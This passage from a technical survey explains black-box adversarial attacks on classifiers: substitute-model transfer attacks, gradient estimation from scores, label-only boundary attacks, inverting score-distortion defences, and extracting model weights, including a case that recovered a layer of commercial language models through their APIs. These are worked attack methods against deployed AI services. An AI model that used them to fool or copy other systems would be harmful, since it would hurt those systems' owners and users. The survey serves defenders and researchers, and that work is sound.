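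That figure probably overstates how well the defence works. It came from a weak attack, a tactic that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape dead ends and that left even the undefended model with 61.5% accuracy. An attacker who knows the formulas could probably do much better. With the published settings, $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, a true margin of 4 appears as either 4.6 or 0.6. The first formula never gives a reading below 1.8 and the second never gives one above it, so the reading shows which formula produced it. The attacker can then solve for the true margin: (4.6 − 1.8) / 0.7 = 4, or (1.8 − 0.6) / 0.3 = 4. The same pattern repeats in every later interval.

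None of the four tactics does this. If the service returns scores precisely enough, the distortion protects the model only while $\tau$ and $h$ stay secret. Keeping two numbers secret is weak protection, because an attacker could probably estimate them from a large set of readings.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that uses the model's own gradients to choose scores that point the attacker in a consistently wrong direction. It adds no randomness, because averaging over repeated queries removes random noise but not an error that is the same every time. With 1,000 queries per image, the better of two adaptive attacks succeeded 30.1% of the time against this defence, compared with 36.2% against a defence that randomly rescales the scores and 40.5% against the later form of the 2022 defence.

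This is some evidence that a fixed bias is harder to undo than noise, but the adaptive attacks were poorly suited to the defence. One averages ten answers to the same query, which is pointless against a defence that gives the same answer each time. The ordinary Square Attack had succeeded 33.8% of the time under the maximum norm, so adapting it may have made it weaker. Tramèr and colleagues treat an adaptive attack that does no better than an ordinary one as a warning sign. Javeri and colleagues tested their own defence, as Fu and colleagues did theirs, and past re-evaluations are a reason to wait for independent tests.

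Score distortion also does not stop label-only attacks, because the labels stay the same. It would be even harder to use in pricing, where distorting the output means charging customers a different price.

### When secrecy is enough

Secrecy makes a model harder to attack. Tramèr and colleagues found no single method that worked on all 13 defences, and concluded that each adaptive attack needs careful tuning by hand. An attacker who doesn't know the defence has to identify it first, which takes time and queries and may attract attention. This advantage may be shrinking, since Fu and colleagues point to a 2021 tool that automates part of the work.

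Nasr and colleagues would give little weight to such delays. They accept defences that, like ciphers, would take an infeasible amount of computation to break, but not ones that a cluster of graphics processors could break in 24 hours. That is the right standard for calling a model robust, but it is sometimes stricter than a firm needs, because a day's delay may be enough to protect a price that changes every hour. However, the attacker has to work out the defence only once and can then use that knowledge against every later price. Delay is therefore enough only if the firm can change the secret faster, and with less effort, than attackers can rediscover it.

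Some defences might contain a secret of that kind. One defence tested in 2018 rebuilds each image from small patches of clean images. Athalye and colleagues defeated it with full knowledge of the process, but they note that it may be stronger against someone who lacks the exact details. A private, randomly chosen set of patches would be easy to replace. It would protect the model only if an attacker could neither succeed by averaging over their own sets, as Athalye and colleagues did with random resizing, nor learn the secret set from the model's answers. A firm can test this by giving its testers everything except the secret and letting them make as many queries as a real attacker could.

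Firms face similar choices with pricing systems. Suppose a firm ignores any rival's price that is more than 20% below the market average. A rival who discovers the rule can post prices 19% below the average for as long as the rule lasts. If the firm instead checks a random sample of its purchased market data against a second source each day, it can announce the policy, because the data supplier still won't know which records the firm will check.

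## Attacks computed on a copy of the model

An attacker who lacks the target's weights can train a substitute model, compute an adversarial example on it with any of the gradient methods described earlier, and send that example to the target. The attack relies on transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool others.

### Building a substitute from 100 drawings

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked models hosted on other companies' servers. They assumed an attacker who sees only labels, has almost no data and knows nothing about the model's internals. Their first target was a classifier of handwritten digits hosted by MetaMind, an online machine-learning service. They uploaded 50,000 training images, and the service trained a network without revealing its design. The attack then went as follows:

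1. Collect a few seed images. In one run, these were 100 digits drawn with a laptop trackpad.
2. Choose a design for the substitute that suits the task, such as a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in an image.
3. Send each image to the target and record the label it returns.
4. Train the substitute on these labelled images.
5. Make a new image from each existing one by moving every pixel a small step $\lambda$ in the direction that raises the substitute's score for the recorded label: $x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x F_{\text{label}}(x))$.
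6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with the larger set.
7. Compute adversarial examples on the finished substitute with the fast gradient sign method and send them to the target.

Step 5 keeps the number of queries manageable. The new images differ from the old ones in the directions that change the substitute's output most, so their labels give more information about where the target switches from one answer to another. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn.

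Each round doubles the set, so 100 drawings become 6,400 labelled images after six rounds. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the MetaMind model misclassified 78.72% of the altered digits. When the seeds were 150 images from the standard test set, it misclassified 84.24%. The substitutes were much less accurate than the target on ordinary digits, at 67.00% and 81.20% compared with 94.97%. A substitute mainly needs to change its answer at roughly the same inputs as the target does. In a test on traffic signs, a substitute with 60.12% accuracy produced attacks that transferred about as well as, or better than, those from two substitutes with 71.42% accuracy.

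Papernot and colleagues then attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google. In one version, they stopped the doubling after three rounds and extended only 400 randomly chosen images in each later round, and they also reversed the direction of the step from time to time. The table shows the share of altered digits that each target misclassified.

| Queries | Amazon, network substitute | Amazon, logistic substitute | Google, network substitute | Google, logistic substitute |
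|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (refined version) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

These were easy targets because both models already got about 8% of ordinary digits wrong, the permitted change was large, and Amazon's model turned out to be a logistic regression. Still, it took only 800 labels to defeat both models almost completely.

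An attack computed on a substitute can succeed more often than the same attack computed on the target itself. Papernot and colleagues trained one target on examples from the fast gradient sign method, with a budget of 0.15. At a budget of 0.3, the method succeeded 10.12% of the time with the target's gradients and 38.54% with the substitute's. The training had masked the target's gradients, but the substitute, trained without the defence, still had useful ones. An attacker with the target's weights could probably have regained the advantage with a stronger method. When the training budget was also 0.3, both attacks succeeded only about 1% of the time.

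### Why attacks transfer

One explanation is that models trained for the same task learn the same fragile patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small permitted change to the input can destroy or reverse that correlation. Training rewards a classifier for using anything predictive, including faint patterns people don't notice. If two models rely on the same faint pattern, an attacker who reverses it fools both.

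To test whether such patterns are predictive, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an existing network gave a chosen wrong answer, then relabelled the image with that answer. A picture might still look like a dog to a person but carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, the new network scored 63.3% when they chose the wrong labels at random. It still scored 43.7% when they gave all images in a class the same wrong label, although a network relying on the images' visible content would then have learned to answer wrongly.

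Ilyas and colleagues also trained five different architectures on images altered to fool one particular network. That network's adversarial examples transferred most often to the architectures that learned most from these images. The explanation predicts this result, though five architectures are a small sample. The researchers accept that other causes may also contribute.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that these patterns are much less useful to models that learn without labels, and regard them as shortcuts specific to one way of training. Their objection leaves the explanation intact for two classifiers that both learned from labels, but it suggests that transfer could be weaker when the target learned differently from the substitute.

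Another explanation compares gradients directly. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, considered an attacker who takes a step of length $\varepsilon$ along the substitute's gradient, $\nabla\hat\ell$. If the target's loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by

$$\Delta \ell = \varepsilon\, \frac{\nabla \hat\ell \cdot \nabla \ell}{\|\nabla \hat\ell\|_2} = \varepsilon\, \|\nabla \ell\|_2 \cos\varphi,$$

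where $\nabla\ell$ is the target's gradient and $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. With the weights, the attacker would follow $\nabla\ell$ itself and raise the loss by $\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell\|_2$. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer.

Suppose the target's gradient is (2, −1, 0.5) and the substitute's is (1, −1, 1). Their cosine is 3.5 / (2.29 × 1.73) = 0.88, so the attacker loses about 12% of the effect by using the substitute. Under the maximum norm, the attacker would lose nothing, because the fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the gradient, which are the same for both models.

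Demontis and colleagues tested several kinds of classifier and found that substitutes whose gradients were better aligned with the target's produced more successful attacks. In their handwriting experiments, the target and the substitute were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images, and the attacker did not query the target. They also found that simpler substitutes usually worked better. A complex model's loss can change a lot when its training data change, so an attack on it may exploit a quirk that the target doesn't share.

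Papernot and colleagues also found that the signs of the substitute's and target's gradients agreed more often than expected by chance, especially at the central pixels, where the digits are. However, their test statistic was lowest for the substitute whose attacks transferred best, so although it is good evidence that the signs are related, it is a poor guide to how well an attack will transfer.

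*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) seems to contradict the gradient account. The researchers studied five large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles (cosines close to 0). Yet untargeted attacks on one network fooled the others between 61% and 95% of the time. When the researchers mapped the networks' decisions around an example image, the boundaries of the correct class lined up closely.

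The two results may be compatible. Liu and colleagues fooled the network on which they computed the attack with an average change of less than 2 per pixel, on a scale of 255, but such small changes transferred poorly. The attacks that transferred well used changes of about 23. If the loss were linear, a change ten times as large would make up for a cosine of only 0.1. But the linear approximation is unreliable for changes that large, so the shape of the boundaries is probably the better explanation for large networks. The shared-features account would explain why those boundaries line up.

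Demontis and colleagues use the whole budget for changing the input to make the substitute as confident as possible in the wrong answer. This leaves some margin for differences between the substitute and the target model, so an attacker using a substitute should prefer this approach to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that works.

### What better knowledge of the target adds

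Knowing the target's architecture helps an attacker, though often less than one might expect. Papernot and colleagues compared nine substitutes, using the same budget and number of training rounds for each. The one with the target's exact architecture had a transfer rate of 75.74%, while the other eight had rates between 43.48% and 65.95%. The three worst had no convolutional layers, so knowing the general type of network mattered more than knowing its exact size. With larger changes to the input, the other substitutes' transfer rates levelled off between 72% and 80%.

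Among the five large networks that Liu and colleagues tested, attacks computed on one network did not consistently work better against others of the same family. Three of the networks were versions of ResNet that differed mainly in depth. Attacks computed on VGG-16, an unrelated design, fooled the smallest ResNet 83% of the time, while attacks computed on the two larger ResNets fooled it 82% and 79% of the time.

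An attacker with suitable data may not need to query the target. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, trained a substitute on 100 labelled digits from the same source as the target's data, with 50 more to check its progress. Targeted attacks on a network succeeded 66% of the time when the attacker could change 10% of the pixels, and 78% when the attacker could change 20%. Transfer rates rose when the attacker could also query the target. Digits are simple, though, and a pricing model would probably be much harder to imitate.

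*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) uses a more realistic test for targets trained on a mixture of public and private data. One of its attackers cannot use a substitute model that has the target's exact architecture or was trained on its complete training set. That attacker may still have some of the same data, since anyone can obtain the public part. A firm that trains on such a mixture should not assume that an attacker has none of its training data.

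Using several substitutes makes a larger difference. Liu and colleagues averaged the outputs of $k$ networks and looked for an image that the average would assign to the label they wanted:

$$\min_{x'} \; -\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, J_i(x')_{t}\Big) + \lambda\, d(x, x').$$

Here $J_i(x')_t$ is the probability network $i$ gives to the attacker's target label $t$, the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, and $d$ measures the change to the image. An image that fools four different networks is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one of them. The table gives the success rates against a network the attacker had not used.

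| Attack | One substitute | Four substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 61–95% | 94–100% |
| Targeted | 0–4% | 11–46% |

The untargeted attacks with four substitutes also needed smaller changes, about 17 per pixel instead of 23. The targeted ones used larger changes, about 30 per pixel, but larger changes alone had not helped the attacks with a single substitute.

Targeted attacks transfer less well because the attacker has to push the image into a chosen class, not just out of the correct one. The boundaries of the correct class lined up well across networks, but the classes on the other side often differed once the image had moved far enough. In the two-dimensional slice that Liu and colleagues mapped, no network assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so an attack within that slice could not have reached most target labels. In another slice, chosen to lead to the wanted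 label, the network not used to compute the attack had a region with that label, but it was much smaller than in the other four. Targeted attacks on digits probably did so much better partly because there are only ten classes.

The attacks also worked on Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service. Liu and colleagues sent it the altered photographs without knowing its model, training data or full list of labels, and they hadn't queried it to build their substitutes. Of the targeted examples computed on four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the picture and 18% received labels close to the intended one. For examples computed on one network, the figures were 57% and 2%. The researchers judged the matches by eye, so these figures are approximate.

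More recent measurements still show attacks succeeding far less often on the target than on the substitute. *ARMOR* (2026) tests a system that uses AI agents to combine and tune attack methods. The system fooled the substitute image detectors every time, but succeeded only 39.6% of the time against an unseen vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. This was the highest rate among the attacks compared, but the changes to the images were more visible. The figure is for one target, so others could be considerably easier or harder to fool.

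### Recovering the model from its answers

A substitute trained on the target's answers is an approximate copy. In model extraction, the attacker goes further and tries to reconstruct the target's function or its weights. If this succeeds, an attacker who started with only query access can compute gradients almost as well as one who was given the model.

For a logistic regression that returns exact scores, this takes only simple algebra. Suppose the model has three inputs and returns the probability

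$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + b)}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + b.$$

Every query therefore gives one linear equation in four unknowns, the three weights and the bias $b$. Four well-chosen queries are enough:

| Query $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ | Score returned | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1.0 | $b = -1$ |
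| (1, 0, 0) | 0.7311 | 1.0 | $w_1 = 1 - (-1) = 2$ |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.1192 | −2.0 | $w_2 = -2 - (-1) = -1$ |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | $w_3 = -0.5 - (-1) = 0.5$ |

Copying a model with $n$ inputs takes $n + 1$ queries. The same method works, without the logarithm, on a price that is a weighted sum of its inputs, if the customer can vary each input independently.

Rounding the scores doesn't protect the model much. With two decimal places, the attacker in this example would estimate the weights as 1.99, −1.00 and 0.51. With one decimal place, the estimates would be 1.69, −1.35 and 0.44. These are noticeably wrong but still have the correct signs, and the fast gradient sign method uses only the signs.

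Returning only labels forces the attacker to make even more queries. A label shows which side of the decision boundary an input is on, so the attacker has to start with two inputs that receive different labels and repeatedly test the midpoint. Ten queries narrow the position of the boundary to about a thousandth of the original distance. Three suitable boundary points determine the weights and bias up to a common scale, which is enough to copy every decision. The attack therefore takes roughly 30 queries instead of four.

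In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Florian Tramèr and co-authors used equation solving to recover the parameters of models hosted on Amazon's and BigML's machine-learning services. They also extracted a small neural network with 20 hidden units. Papernot and colleagues report that recovering its 2,225 parameters took 108,200 label queries, or about 49 per parameter.

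Much larger models can also leak part of their weights. In its last step, a typical language model multiplies $h$ internal numbers by a matrix to get a score for every token, or piece of text, in its vocabulary. There may be tens of thousands of scores, but they all depend on the same $h$ numbers. If $h$ were 2, any third list of scores would be a combination of two independent earlier ones. An attacker who collects enough lists of scores can therefore find $h$ by counting how many are independent. Factorising the collected lists then gives the matrix, up to an unknown linear transformation of the internal numbers.

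Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this to commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. For less than $20 in queries, they recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that $h$ was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. The interfaces returned scores for only a few tokens at a time, but the researchers could recover the rest with an option that let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

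That attack recovered one layer out of many. To compute the gradient of the output with respect to the input, an attacker would also need the layers before it, and the algebra doesn't extend to them because they are nonlinear. The number of queries is another obstacle. At 49 queries per parameter, a network with 100,000 weights would need about 4.9 million, and the rate might be different for a deeper network. Papernot and colleagues trained substitutes of about that size with only 2,000 queries, but they didn't try to match the target's weights.

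Approximate copies have limits too. After nine rounds of queries, the best substitute that Papernot and colleagues trained agreed with a target network on 89% of test digits. When the target was a decision tree, which decides by a series of yes-or-no tests, no substitute agreed with it more than 63% of the time, possibly because a tree's output changes in jumps. A pricing model built from trees might therefore be harder to copy with a smooth substitute, although an attacker could try a tree as the substitute.

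An attacker who wants to change the target's answer to a single input only needs the copy to be accurate near that input. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, start with the target's answers to 300 inputs: the one under attack and its nearest neighbours in a larger sample. They train a small substitute model on these answers, attack it and try the resulting input on the target. If the attempt fails, they add the target's answer to the training data, narrow the search area and try again.

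Chistyakova and Pautov prove that this method finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds, under assumptions they call mild. One is that the substitute confidently matches the target on every input in its training data. Some inputs have no adversarial example within the budget, so the assumptions must exclude them. They also report better results than existing black-box attacks on ImageNet. If those results hold up, the difficulty of copying a whole network protects its owner less than one would expect from the number of weights.

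## Attacks that only send queries

An attacker can also attack the target directly, without building a copy. They send an input, look at the answer, change the input and send it again until the target gives the answer they want. This needs no training data and doesn't rely on transfer, but it can take a great many queries. The number depends heavily on whether the target returns scores or only labels.

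### Estimating the gradient from scores

With scores, an attacker can measure the gradient that someone with the weights would compute. Let $L(x)$ be the loss, which the attacker works out from the returned scores, and let $e_i$ stand for a change of one unit in input $i$ alone. For a small $h$,

$$L(x \pm h e_i) \approx L(x) \pm h\,g_i + \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 c_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for that input and $c_i$ measures how the loss curves. Subtracting the "minus" version from the "plus" version cancels everything except $2h\,g_i$, which gives the finite-difference estimate:

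$$g_i \approx \frac{L(x+he_i) - L(x-he_i)}{2h}.$$

In the linear model used earlier, with weights (2, −1, 0.5), raising the first input by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, and lowering it by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.02. The two scores differ by 0.04 and the two inputs by 0.02, and 0.04 / 0.02 gives the first weight, 2.

Estimating a gradient this way takes two queries per input value. The image classifier Inception v3 has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 input values, so one gradient takes 536,406 queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) cite this figure in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* to explain why the direct method is impractical. Forty steps of projected gradient descent would take about 21 million queries, whereas an attacker with the weights needs 40 forward and backward passes. Comparing each changed image with a single query of the original would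 halve the count, but the curvature term would no longer cancel. The method is far more practical for models with few inputs. A gradient for a pricing model with 20 inputs takes 40 queries, if the attacker can vary every input.

To save queries on images, Ilyas and colleagues changed all the inputs at once, using a method called natural evolution strategies. They drew a random direction $u$, with each entry from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and queried the target a small distance $\sigma$ away on either side. The difference between the two answers gives the slope along $u$, which is $u \cdot g$. Over $m$ such directions, the estimate is

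$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[L(x+\sigma u_j) - L(x-\sigma u_j)\big]\,u_j.$$

On average, $(u \cdot g)\,u$ equals the true gradient $g$. Its entry $i$ is $u_i^2 g_i$ plus cross terms $u_i u_k g_k$. The average of $u_i^2$ is 1 and the average of each cross term is 0, which leaves $g_i$.

The attack used 50 queries for each gradient estimate and passed the estimate's sign to projected gradient descent. An estimate from 25 directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions is very rough, with a cosine to the true gradient of only about 0.01. The attack still works because, over hundreds of steps, the random errors largely cancel out while the small correct parts add up.

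### Random search

The Square Attack, from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, uses scores without estimating a gradient at all. Under the maximum norm it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each stripe's colour values up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, set the change throughout the square to either $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$.
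3. Query the result. Keep the new square if it reduces the margin between the correct class and the next best, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat, with smaller squares as the search goes on, until the model answers wrongly. The first squares cover 5% of the image.

Almost every pixel therefore stays at the limit of the budget throughout the attack, where changes affect a linear model's output most. The squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer processes small square patches, because a square covers more complete patches than other shapes of the same area. On ResNet-50, an attack that changed scattered pixels independently needed 401 queries on average. Grouping the pixels into squares cut this to 153, and shifting each colour in the same direction across the square cut it to 73. These savings came from general knowledge of how such networks process images, and they probably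 wouldn't carry over to a pricing model that takes a row of numbers as input.

The table compares the Square Attack with Bandits, an earlier attack that estimates gradients. Both attacks were untargeted, with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries per ImageNet photograph. The query counts cover only successful attacks.

| Model | Bandits, average queries | Square Attack, average queries | Square Attack, median queries | Square Attack, failures |
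|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 957 | 197 | 24 | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 727 | 73 | 11 | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 | 394 | 31 | 1 | 0.0% |

The median was one query, so the starting stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half the images, before the attacker had learned anything from the model's outputs.

Random search can also succeed where an attacker who has the weights fails because the gradients are masked. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the defended handwriting classifier of Mądry and colleagues against changes of up to 2.0 in Euclidean distance, a kind of change it had not been trained to resist. Projected gradient descent with 100 restarts reduced its accuracy to 59.8%, while the Square Attack reduced it to 16.7% within 10,000 queries. A developer who tests a model only with gradient attacks could therefore badly overestimate its robustness, even against attackers who can only send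 queries.

General-purpose search methods do much worse. In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) ran several of them, including evolutionary algorithms, against a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned full scores, with up to 250,000 queries per run. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, every method effectively failed. In one setting, differential evolution changed 2.6% of the classifier's answers, but always on the first query, so searching further added no successes. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 or 0.2, most methods changed more than half of the answers. All the methods ran with default settings, so the failures at 0.01 are weak evidence that the classifier was hard to attack.

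### Working from labels alone

A small change to an input usually leaves its label the same, so an attacker who sees only labels can't tell whether the change helped. Small changes produce different labels only near a decision boundary, where the target switches from one answer to another. Label-only attacks therefore start with an input that the target already gets wrong, however different it looks from the original, and move it closer to the original while keeping the wrong answer.

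*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first such attack to work on large image classifiers. An untargeted attack starts from random noise, and a targeted one starts from any image that the model places in the wanted class. At each step the attacker makes a small random move that stays the same distance from the original image, then checks the label. If the label is still wrong, they take a small step towards the original and check again. They undo any move that restores the correct label. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of these moves, about half the random moves should keep the label wrong, so the attacker shortens the moves when far fewer than half succeed and lengthens them otherwise.

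Given enough queries, this method finds changes about as small as those found by attacks that use the weights. On ResNet-50, the median squared change per pixel value was $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ for the Carlini–Wagner attack and $0.75 \times 10^{-7}$ for DeepFool, both of which use gradients. Brendel and colleagues also used it on two commercial Clarifai models, which recognised brands and celebrities. Hiding the scores therefore lengthens the search but doesn't prevent a precise attack.

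The Boundary Attack is wasteful because it learns almost nothing from a rejected move. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both kinds of answer to estimate which way the boundary faces:

1. Start from an input that the target gets wrong.
2. Bisect the line between this input and the original, as in the label-only extraction described earlier, until the point lies just on the wrong side of the boundary.
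3. Send many copies of that point, each with a tiny random change $u_b$. Record $\phi_b = +1$ if the answer is wrong and $-1$ if it is right, then average the products $\phi_b u_b$.
4. Step in the averaged direction, deeper into the region of wrong answers. If the step restores the correct label, halve it until the answer is wrong again.
5. Return to step 2 and bisect towards the original from the new point.

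Suppose a model has two inputs and its hidden score for a wrong answer has the gradient (2, −1). At the decision boundary, the changes (1, 0) and (0, −1) produce a wrong answer, while (−1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the right one. Multiplying each change by +1 if the answer is wrong and −1 if it is right, then averaging the results, gives (0.5, −0.5). The signs are correct, but the estimate doesn't show that the first input matters twice as much as the second. A larger set of random directions would recover that ratio too.

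Bisecting takes about 26 queries for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with the published settings for the Euclidean norm. Estimating the direction takes more, because the attacker sends 100 copies in the first round and $100\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$. The table gives the median Euclidean change that each attack had reached on ImageNet photographs against a 50-layer ResNet.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
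|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 87.49 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 82.91 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 40.92 | 10.95 |

A distance of 2.30 is equivalent to changing every colour value by about 1.5 steps out of 255. HopSkipJump reached that distance in 5,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 2.71 after 20,000. Targeted attacks remained much harder, partly because the starting photograph of the wanted class may lead to a poor part of the boundary.

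These experiments also allow a fairly direct comparison between attacks that use scores and attacks that use only labels. On ResNet-50, with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 and any wrong answer counted as a success, the Square Attack needed a median of 11 queries. Under the same norm, HopSkipJump still had a median change of 0.057 after 1,000 queries, so no more than half the images were within the 0.05 limit. The two teams used different photographs and perhaps different copies of the network, but that can't explain a difference of around a hundredfold. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes a similar gap among current attacks, in which strong score-based attacks need dozens of queries and label-only attacks need thousands.

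The number of queries an attack needs also depends on the target. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, compared 29 query-based attacks and found that inputs far from the decision boundary took more queries. Two newer designs, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, were harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, apparently because their boundaries are smoother. Chen and colleagues had seen little difference between two architectures trained on the same data, but both were convolutional networks of a similar generation.

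### Three kinds of restricted access

Ilyas and colleagues measured the effect of withholding scores more directly by attacking the same Inception v3 network under three sets of restrictions. Each attack had to make the network output a randomly chosen wrong label with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05. They used 1,000 photographs for the first two sets of restrictions and 100 for the third.

| Setting | What the attacker sees | Success | Median queries |
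|---|---|---|---|
| Query-limited | A score for every class | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Partial-information | The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Label-only | The top label | 90% | 2.7 million |

In the query-limited setting, the attacker sees every score but must use few queries. The attack described above, which estimates gradients from random directions, belongs to this setting.

In the partial-information setting, if the attacker wants the label "dog" and starts from a picture of skiers, "dog" won't be the top label, so the target returns no score for it. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from a photograph of the wanted class. They moved it as close to the original picture as they could without losing the wanted label. They then used estimated gradients to raise that label's score, which let them move the image closer again, and repeated the two steps.

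The label-only attack follows the same plan but has no score to work with, so it estimates one. The attacker sends 50 copies of an image, each with tiny random changes, and counts how many receive the wanted label. The count can replace the score because nearly all the copies receive that label when the image is well inside the label's region, and fewer do when it is near the edge. Each score now takes 50 queries, so a gradient estimate that used to take 50 queries takes 2,500. This accounts for almost all of the 54-fold increase in queries over the partial-information setting.

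The figure of 2.7 million queries comes from one inefficient way of using labels. Chen and colleagues report that HopSkipJump needs fewer queries than this attack because it doesn't build a score first. A firm that removes scores from its answers should expect an attack to need many more queries, but not necessarily 200 times as many.

Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels photographs. The service had thousands of possible labels but no published list of them. For each image it returned only some labels, with confidence scores that were apparently not probabilities. The attackers started from a photograph of a dog and used the partial-information method to produce a picture that looked like a photograph of skiers, staying within $\varepsilon = 0.1$ of that photograph. The service labelled the picture "dog" with a score of 91%, although it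 had not returned that label for the original photograph of the skiers. This shows that such an attack was possible in 2018, but one picture is not enough to estimate how often it would succeed.

### Why a partial score has helped so little

The results above suggest that seeing the top score helps an attacker a great deal. That seems to conflict with the experiment described earlier, in which an attack that used the top score mostly did worse than SignFlip, which uses only the label. Suya and colleagues gave each attacker up to 100,000 queries to produce a chosen wrong label. They compared SignFlip with their own adaptation of the Square Attack and with the partial-information attack of Ilyas and colleagues.

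The adapted Square Attack also starts from an image of the target class and works towards the original. At first it performed badly because it moved closer only after the loss had passed a fixed threshold. Suya and colleagues improved it by halving the threshold after every ten failures in a row. It then clearly beat the older partial-information attack as the number of queries grew.

The two findings are compatible. Ilyas and colleagues compared two attacks of their own, one of which used labels inefficiently. Label-only methods then improved faster than methods for partial scores. An attacker can always ignore a score, so returning one can't weaken the best possible attack. A firm that published its top score because known attacks make poor use of it would be taking a risk.

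Hiding all but the top score gives little protection against untargeted attacks. Suya and colleagues point out that most score-based attacks need only the score of the correct class, which remains the top score until the attack succeeds. Similarly, someone trying to lower a price needs only the seller's quote.

### What limits the number of queries

Queries can cost money and take time. In 2018, Clarifai charged $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500, which were free. In 2019, Google allowed 1,800 requests a minute to its image service. The table applies Clarifai's price and Google's limit to the median attacks on Inception v3, leaving out the free predictions.

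| What the attacker sees | Median queries | Cost at $2.40 per 1,000 | Time at 1,800 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every score | 11,550 | $28 | 6 minutes |
| Top label and score | 49,624 | $119 | 28 minutes |
| Top label only | 2.7 million | $6,480 | 25 hours |

Limits this generous would stop few attackers who see scores. An attacker using HopSkipJump can also send most queries in batches, because the attacker chooses all the copies in a round before seeing any answers. A seller can set a much tighter limit, since an ordinary customer rarely needs more than a few quotes. At 20 quotes a day, 11,550 queries would take more than 577 days. The attacker might open more accounts, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to obtain or the seller can tell which ones belong to the same person.

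The owner can also look for long runs of nearly identical inputs, which both kinds of query attack send. Chen and colleagues note that a service could treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud. The attacker's most direct response is to send fewer queries. Zheng and colleagues found that the score-based attacks that also used a substitute model were the most query-efficient, which is consistent with the drop from 2,317 queries to 117 described earlier.

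An attacker can also use more computing time to choose each query. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the answers so far and uses it to pick the next input. In an untargeted label-only test by Suya and colleagues, it succeeded more often than a faster attack called RayS when queries were scarce, but RayS did much better when both had the same running time. RayS would suit an attacker who has a copy of the model on their own hardware, even if encryption hides the weights, because the model's owner can't see the queries or charge for them.

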